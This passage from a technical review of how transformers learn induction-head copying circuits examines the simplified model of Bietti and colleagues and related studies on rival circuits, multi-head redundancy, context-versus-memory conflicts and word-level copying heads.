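The training data give little reason for such a gap, because neither word was a global partner of $A$ and both were equally likely to follow $A$ as trigger outputs. Measuring the stored scores for individual prompts would show whether the gap exists, but Wang and Sato support their explanation only with inequalities.

The experiment also doesn't test the claim about position, because the $B_1$ pairs always came first. The mixed prompts were unlike any training sequence, where a trigger had only one output and an ordinary word was followed only by its stored partners, so the model had no examples of how to resolve a conflict between two new continuations.

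### When a repeat is worth copying

Bietti and colleagues observed a different pattern in models trained with random triggers. These models usually followed the induction head, but tended to follow the global statistics when the retrieved character was already among the top global predictions. Bietti and colleagues give no figures for how often this happened.

In the trained models, copying prevailed mainly for unlikely tokens, which the additive formula does not predict. Under the formula, a copied token wins most easily when its global probability is already high. To beat a rival with probability 0.3, a token with probability 0.2 needs a $\tau_3$ of 0.41, while a token with probability 0.001 needs 5.7.

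The observed behaviour makes sense as inference about which characters are triggers. If an unlikely character follows "h", the "h" is probably a trigger, and the same character will follow it again. If "e" follows "h", this reveals little, because "e" often follows an ordinary "h" too. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the current character is a trigger before any evidence arrives. Suppose the same follower, with global probability $\pi$, has appeared after it $n$ times without exception. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it is a trigger are

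$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{1/N}{\pi^n}.$$

The factor $1/N$ appears only once because a trigger's output is random the first time and certain afterwards. With $\rho = 0.15$ and $N = 65$, and ignoring evidence from other characters, the probability of a trigger is:

| Global probability of the follower | Seen once | Seen twice | Seen five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 73% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
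| 0.03 | 8% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 2.9% | 53% |

An ideal predictor would therefore copy a rare follower after seeing it once, but would need several repeats before giving much weight to a common one. The additive formula cannot represent this, because a character's only follower has a share of 1 whether it has appeared once or five times. A character with two different followers in one sequence cannot be a trigger, so an ideal predictor would return to the global statistics. The formula instead divides the copying score between the two followers.

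### What a feed-forward layer can settle

Bietti and colleagues suggest that with random triggers, $W_F$ may learn to use the copied token as well as the current one, which may also be why some recall scores worsen late in training. Because $W_F$ is linear, it responds to each token separately, so its response to a copied token doesn't depend on the current one. It can strengthen or weaken the copying of a particular character only across all contexts. For example, it could give copied "e"s less weight than copied "Z"s, since "e" more often appears as an ordinary next character, but it cannot make the weight of a copied "e" depend on the character before it.

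For example, suppose that "a" has a global probability of 0.3 after both "h" and "m", while "e" has 0.2 after "h" and 0.001 after "m". The model should ignore a single copied "e" after "h" and predict "a", but it should follow a copied "e" after "m". Copying must therefore raise the score of "e" relative to "a" by less than 0.41 after "h" and by more than 5.7 after "m". A linear layer that keeps the bigram scores correct can only raise it by the same amount in both cases.

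One hidden unit in a nonlinear layer could respond only when the current token is "h" and the copied token is "e", and then lower the score of "e". There are 4,225 such pairs of characters, and the feed-forward layers in the ordinary two-layer transformer of Bietti and colleagues have only 512 hidden units each, too few for one unit per pair. But the layer would mainly need to cover the pairs that are common in Shakespeare. Bietti and colleagues leave open how training would produce such units.

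The second attention layer offers another solution, even if the feed-forward layer is linear. The query contains $w_E(h)$, and the key at the position after an earlier "h" contains $w_E(e)$ as well as the trace of "h". The matching memory could store the pair (h, e) with a negative weight, which would reduce attention to an "e" after "h" without affecting an "e" after "m". The head trained by Chen, Bruna and Bietti similarly stopped attending to generic tokens after the trigger. If the preference Bietti and colleagues observed also holds in their simplified model, it probably comes from attention, because that model's feed-forward layer cannot produce it.

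### The same conflict in language models

In larger models, the stored knowledge is often a fact, and the copied token comes from a prompt that contradicts it. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) traced this conflict in GPT-2 small. A few attention heads strongly promoted the false answer from the prompt, and two others opposed it. All of these heads attended mainly to the false token, so the opposing heads appear to lower its score rather than retrieve the fact from elsewhere in the prompt. The model gave the factual answer in 4.13% of cases, and in 0.65% with the two opposing heads disabled.

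In the additive formula, heads that weaken all copying would lower $\tau_3$ whether a statement is true or false. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) finds signs that one of the two heads suppresses copying more generally. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025), however, reports that the same component can favour stored or contextual knowledge depending on what earlier layers have added to the residual stream. In its experiments, half of the heads that most strongly promoted the context in one kind of conflict had the opposite effect in another, so a fixed multiplier cannot describe these heads.

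Stronger stored knowledge makes a model less likely to follow the context, as the formula predicts. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found in five language models that each unit increase in the logarithm of a fact's popularity reduced the odds of following the context by 31–40%. In the formula, each unit increase in the log-probability of the stored answer reduces the odds of the copied token against it by 63%. The two figures need not match, because a fact's popularity is only a rough guide to the probability that a model gives it.

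Researchers have also found that they can push a model towards the context or towards its stored knowledge by editing its activations along certain directions in the residual stream. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that this does not show whether the unedited model uses those directions to choose.

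## Which results survive when the simplifications are removed

The matrices in the simplified model are easy to interpret because Bietti and colleagues froze or left out much of an ordinary transformer. In their freezing experiments, they also trained only on repeated outputs. The table lists the evidence on what happens when each restriction is removed.

| Simplification | Evidence on removing it |
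|---|---|
| Frozen embeddings and value matrices | Tested, on the same bigram task |
| Queries fixed at the identity | An argument about storage, and the same test |
| Linear feed-forward layer | The same test |
| No normalisation | An argument about gradients, and the same test |
| One head per layer | Tested; single matrices lose their known roles |
| Two layers | Tested on a related task; rival circuits appear |
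| Population gradients | Experiments with finite batches; proofs only for related models |
| Loss on repeated outputs only | Tested in joint training, but without the freezing experiments |

### Training every parameter

In one run, Bietti and colleagues trained all the weights, including the embeddings, replaced $W_F$ with a two-layer nonlinear network, and normalised the input to each block. The loss, copying accuracy and recall scores developed much as they had in the simplified model, so the copying circuit does not depend on freezing most of the network.

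In this run, however, the recall scores are weaker evidence of what each matrix has learned. The score for $W_K^2$ measures how well the matrix links $w_E(k)$ to the trace $W_O^1 W_V^1 w_E(k)$. A high score shows that $W_K^2$ has learned this pair if only $W_K^2$ can change, but when everything is trained, the score may instead reflect changes in the embeddings or the first layer's value and output matrices. The score for $W_O^2$ has the same problem because it depends on the trained $W_V^2$ and the trained output embeddings.

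Bietti and colleagues did not repeat the freezing experiments in this larger model, so the evidence that the output memory has to form first still comes from the simplified one. They also used the same task, with 65 characters and artificial triggers. A model trained on natural text is more likely to learn similar embeddings for related words, which would break the near-orthogonality that the memories rely on.

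A matrix with two stored pairs shows the effect. If the two inputs overlap by $c$, the two outputs also overlap by $c$, and both pairs have weight 1, then

$$\text{correct score} = 1 + c^2, \qquad \text{wrong score} = 2c, \qquad \text{lead} = (1-c)^2.$$

The lead falls from 0.83 at the random overlap of 0.09 to 0.25 at an overlap of 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.9. Training can restore it by giving the wrong pairs negative weights, but the matrix then no longer resembles the equal-weight construction. Bietti and colleagues list structured embeddings among the things a model of language would have to include.

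### Keys and queries as a product

An ordinary attention head has separate query and key matrices, often with fewer dimensions than the residual stream. Bietti and colleagues argue that their product can store the same pairs as one full matrix. Let the target be $W_* = \sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, and let $U$ and $V$ have sizes $d \times d'$ and $d' \times d$, with $d' \le d$. Both start at random values, $U_0$ and $V_0$, whose entries have variance $1/d$. Adding the kind of update that one gradient step gives each of them yields

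$$U = U_0 + \sum_i y_i\,(V_0 x_i)^\top, \qquad V = V_0 + \sum_i (U_0^\top y_i)\, x_i^\top.$$

The product $UV$ has four terms. Two of them, the update to $U$ times $V_0$ and $U_0$ times the update to $V$, each give every stored pair a score of about $d'/d$. The other two contribute only noise. Multiplying $UV$ by $d/(2d')$ therefore gives stored pairs a score of about 1 and all other pairs a score near 0.

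Narrower heads are noisier because, even with exactly orthogonal embeddings, the scores for incorrect characters have a spread of $1/\sqrt{d'}$, where $d'$ is the head's dimension. If four heads divide 128 dimensions equally, $d'$ is 32 and the spread is 0.18. The largest of the 64 incorrect scores is typically about 0.42, while the correct score is $1 \pm 0.25$, so one head could still recall nearly all 65 characters.

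This argument covers storage and a single step but not the speed of learning. Fixing the query matrix at the identity removes one of the learning delays in the proof by Wang and colleagues, so the simplified model may learn the right pairs at unrealistic times in training.

### Normalisation and nonlinear units

For normalisation, Bietti and colleagues consider a model that divides a matrix's output $Wx$ by its length before prediction. Let $r = Wx/\|Wx\|$ be the normalised output, and let $e_k$ be the prediction error for token $k$, the model's probability minus the true one. The gradient becomes

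$$\nabla_W L = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\frac{1}{\|Wx\|} \sum_k e_k\, \big(w_U(k) - (r^\top w_U(k))\, r\big)\, x^\top\Big].$$

The prediction errors and outer products are the same as in Lemma 1. The subtraction removes the part of $w_U(k)$ that already points along $Wx$. Once $W$ maps "q" onto the direction of "u", the association between them stops growing. Bietti and colleagues expect this to limit the size of the weights and to make common and rare tokens more equal in the finished memory.

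At a random start, $Wx$ is nearly orthogonal to every output embedding, so the subtraction changes almost nothing and the analysis of the first gradient step still holds. The analysis would not work from $W = 0$, because $Wx$ would then have no direction. The formula covers normalisation after the matrix, whereas the full run normalised the input to each block. A stream that holds four nearly orthogonal vectors of length 1 has length 2, so normalising it halves each vector, though larger weights can compensate.

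A nonlinear feed-forward layer should make recall cleaner, because the thresholds that let it detect sets of tokens can also filter out noise. At $d = 128$, a threshold of 0.35 blocks nearly all accidental overlaps and leaves a signal of about 0.65 for the right token. Bietti and colleagues note that this may increase capacity while requiring more computation.

### Several heads sharing the work

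Bietti and colleagues also trained a two-layer model with four heads per layer. One first-layer head did most of the attending to the previous token, but different second-layer heads shared the matching and copying, so one could not specify in advance the role of any single $W_K^2$ or $W_O^2$.

Scoring each head separately could even miss a memory that works. Suppose two heads together retrieve "b". One scores "b" at 0.4 and "e" at 0.5, while the other scores "b" at 0.4 and "s" at 0.5. Each head fails the recall test, but their outputs add up to 0.8 for "b" and only 0.5 each for "e" and "s".

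Singh and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in their image-labelling model, which had eight heads in the second layer. The model reached 98% accuracy when they switched off every head in that layer except the strongest. Accuracy was also about 98% when they switched off only the strongest head, because the weaker heads together could replace it. Removing any other single head had almost no effect, so a researcher who tested heads only by removing them one at a time would wrongly conclude that most of them do nothing useful.

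In the first layer, three heads attended to the previous token, and the connections between the layers were many-to-many. The small language model that Hoogland and colleagues trained has a similar arrangement. *Embryology of a Language Model* includes five of its heads in the circuit: two that attend to the previous token, one that attends to the current token, and two in the second layer.

### Rival circuits in three layers

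With more than two layers, a model can build the same circuit in several places. The earlier symmetry proof reduced a two-layer model to a few numbers. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) extend that proof to any number of layers and heads in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. They describe the weights as a sum of simple links, such as "attend to the previous position" or "output the token that this head retrieved". If the weights start as such a sum, population gradient descent keeps them in that form.

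The theorem removes the limit on depth but still assumes orthonormal embeddings, a single matrix for keys and queries, and fixed value maps. It also does not prove that training from arbitrary weights moves the weights towards these sums, although this happened in the experiments.

A two-layer model with one head per layer has 28 possible links, and four of them grew during training. Three make up the copying circuit. The fourth links each common token to a memorised partner, much as $W_F$ stores bigrams, and the model learned it first. Once that link is strong, the gradient for copying shrinks to a fraction of its former size:

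$$f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v.$$

Here $f_r$ is the share of rare tokens, which have no memorised partner, and $f_v$ is how often a common token's successor differs from its usual partner. If both are 10%, copying keeps only 19% of its gradient. This supports Bietti and colleagues' explanation for weaker copying memories in models trained on bigram outputs. By contrast, in a long context, showing the relevant pair $b$ times multiplies the copying gradient by about $b$.

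In a three-layer model with one head per layer, copying can use layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3. Musat and colleagues varied the initial strength of two matching links, one between layers 1 and 2 and the other between layers 2 and 3, and recorded which circuit formed.

| Winning circuit | Starting conditions that favoured it |
|---|---|
| Layers 2 and 3 | Strong link between layers 2 and 3 |
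| Layers 1 and 3 | Strong link between layers 1 and 2 |
| Layers 1 and 2 | Both links strong |

The starting strength of a circuit's own parts does not determine the outcome alone, because the circuits also affect one another. The two circuits that begin in layer 1 share a previous-token head and can help each other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs layer 2 to find previous tokens, which conflicts with the circuit in layers 1 and 2, where layer 2 does the matching. Musat and colleagues suggest that a strong link between layers 2 and 3 can indirectly help the circuit in layers 1 and 2 by holding back the one in layers 1 and 3.

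For the learning order, this means layer 2's key-query matrix could become either a previous-token memory or a matching memory. To compute a recall score, the researcher must know which one it will become, and early in training that may still be undecided.

### Stages in a task that requires more than copying

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained a two-layer model on sequences in which the answer need not appear. Each sequence shows four items with their labels and then asks for the label of another item. Three different tasks assign labels to the same items, so the model has to infer from the examples which task applies. With one head per layer, it passed through three stages:

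| Accuracy | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 30–40% | Final item attends to itself | Final item attends to itself |
| About 75% | Final item attends to the labels | Final item attends to itself |
| 100% | Each label attends to its item | Final item attends to the labels |

The first stage uses only stored associations, so it resembles the early learning of global bigrams. In the second, the model uses the labels without knowing which item each belongs to. Minegishi and colleagues explain the gain with a simpler version that has two tasks, $K$ items and no shared or repeated labels. The final item then has two candidate labels. If one of them appears in the context, it belongs to another item and cannot be the answer. Four of the other $K-1$ items appear, so this happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, and the expected accuracy is

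$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}.$$

That is 79% for eight items and 56% for 32. Models restricted to this circuit matched the predictions closely.

The first layer learns to connect neighbouring tokens only in the last stage, at about the same time as the second layer learns to use the result. With two heads per layer, accuracy rose smoothly, but the attention measures jumped. One head kept a pattern like that of the first stage while the other developed the final circuit. A smooth accuracy curve in a large model is therefore weak evidence that its circuits form gradually.

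The final circuit also has a counterpart in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer language model. When the model was given two labelled reviews and a third to classify, its early layers attended more from labels to their reviews, and its later layers attended more from the query to the labels. This matches the small model's layer arrangement, but it is impossible to tell from a finished network which layer learned first.

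### Copying with random keys and queries

The memory account places two of the three copying memories in key-query matrices. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) froze all the key and query weights of transformers at random values and trained the rest. They compared these models with fully trained ones and with models whose attention patterns were random and the same for every input.

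| Training | Retrieval from up to 30 pairs | Repeated lookups | Loss on Wikipedia text | Loss on educational web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 100% | 99.99% | 2.78 | 3.05 |
| Keys and queries frozen | 97.01% | 96.73% | 3.07 | 3.16 |
| Attention pattern fixed | 11.24% | 48.58% | 3.73 | 4.08 |

Copying requires attention that depends on the input, but the key and query weights do not have to be trained. In a model with these weights frozen, a first-layer head attended to the previous token and a second-layer head attended to the token to retrieve.

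One way to get this result in the simplified model is to store the matching pairs in the first layer's output. If $W_K^2$ is a frozen random matrix $R$, training could give the first layer the value-output product

$$W_O^1 W_V^1 = \sum_k \big(R^\top w_E(k)\big)\, w_E(k)^\top.$$

A token then matches its own trace with a score of $\|R^\top w_E(k)\|^2 \approx 1$, while other tokens score near zero. $W_K^2$ would have a high recall score although training had never changed it. When Bietti and colleagues froze both key-query matrices, copying stayed poor because they had also frozen the embeddings and the first layer's value and output matrices, so training could not make another part of the model do the matching.

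The frozen models lost accuracy faster than ordinary ones as the number of pairs grew. Models in which only the input and output embeddings were trained were even more fragile. On ten-digit addition, they were perfect with two layers but under 24% accurate with eight. Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra layers, which make the vectors for different tokens more similar. The three sets of pairs therefore seem a better guide to what a copying model must learn than the matrices that store them in the simplified model.

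### Order and timing in language models

In the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, previous-token heads formed before induction heads, and the positional embeddings became useful only after the model had learned bigrams. Other random seeds gave similar stages. The simplified model has a distinct vector for each position from the start, so it skips learning useful positional embeddings, a step that may have to come before the previous-token memory.

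*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), by contrast, found that the two kinds of head emerged together, when the loss dropped around step 200. The two results may be compatible, because attention patterns cannot show when matching began to form. Neither study scored an output matrix, so neither tested whether the output memory forms first outside simplified tasks.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* reports that model size hardly affects when copying begins. This fits the gradients in Theorem 3, which depend on vocabulary size and sequence length but not on embedding dimension. In the same experiments, no induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, and larger batches produced weaker heads after a billion tokens. With a context of 1,024 tokens, the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64, although larger batches formed the heads in fewer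 updates.

Copying is also an early stage of a longer development. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* reports that induction heads appear in Pythia models near step 1,000 of 143,000. Function-vector heads, which represent the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate, appear near step 16,000. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), Pythia models first learned to copy a repeated name and only later to suppress it where the other name was correct.

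That work also found information about the repetition in the first feed-forward block. Replacing the block's output with its output for a sentence without the repetition improved predictions in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The simplified model has no feed-forward layer at that point, so it cannot represent this effect.

### Longer matches, whole words and meaning

The construction matches a single token. To match "c a" and not just "a", the model needs another first-layer head that copies the token from two places back, with its own remapping. The scores for each matching token add, so if each contributes 5, a full match scores 10 and a partial match scores 5. The softmax then gives the full match about 150 times as much attention as the partial one. The three-head models of Edelman and colleagues learned to use two preceding tokens, so the memory account can be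 extended to longer matches.

Models that fill in masked words need another change. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examined six masked diffusion language models, which recover hidden tokens and can attend both forwards and backwards. Every hidden position starts with the same mask embedding, so the current token cannot supply the query. First-layer heads instead bring information about a neighbouring token to both the query and the key. For matching on the previous token, the matching memory would become

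$$W_K^2 = \sum_k \big(W_O^1 W_V^1 w_E(k)\big)\big(W_O^1 W_V^1 w_E(k)\big)^\top.$$

The learning order in Theorem 3 would not hold if every position could attend to the whole text. In the theorem's setting, the matching memory can start learning first because each position averages over a different set of earlier tokens, which leaves stronger traces at some positions than at others. With access to the whole text, uniform attention would give every position the same average, so the matching memory would have no such differences to learn from until the first layer became selective.

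*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* describes heads that copy whole words. A model may split "waxwing", the paper's example, into "w", "ax" and "wing", which an ordinary induction head copies one at a time. To find heads that copy whole words instead, Feucht and colleagues took a head's output just before a repeated word, inserted it into a run without the repetition, and measured the probability of the word's second piece. The outputs of some heads raised this probability, which suggests that those heads carried the word as a unit. They tended to attend to the end of the word to be copied, where models usually store its meaning.

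Disabling the word-level heads in Llama-2-7B, an open language model, made it worse at translating and naming synonyms, but not at copying nonsense. Disabling the token-level heads ruined its copying of nonsense, and with 32 of them disabled, the model paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have repeated exactly. In OLMo-2-7B, some word-level heads had copied single tokens earlier in training, which suggests that word-level heads can develop from token-level ones. The pattern was less clear in Pythia.

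The construction cannot copy a whole word of several tokens, because its first layer looks back a fixed distance and its output memory returns one token. It comes closer to matching words by meaning if the embeddings are learned. By the formula for overlapping pairs, two related words with an overlap of 0.8 would match with a score of 1.6, against 1.64 for an exact match. The overlap would therefore help a model match synonyms, but it also makes exact copying harder. The theory assumes nearly orthogonal embeddings, so it does not cover how training balances these two effects.

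The account also does not explain why copying sometimes fades. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which small models lost in-context learning when trained for much longer. In the bigram task, the outputs change with every sequence, so memorised answers can never replace copying. Where pairs recur across sequences, memorising them would shrink the copying gradient, as in the theorem of Musat and colleagues, and weight decay might then weaken the circuit. But the theorem describes slower growth of the circuit and does not show that a finished one would decay.
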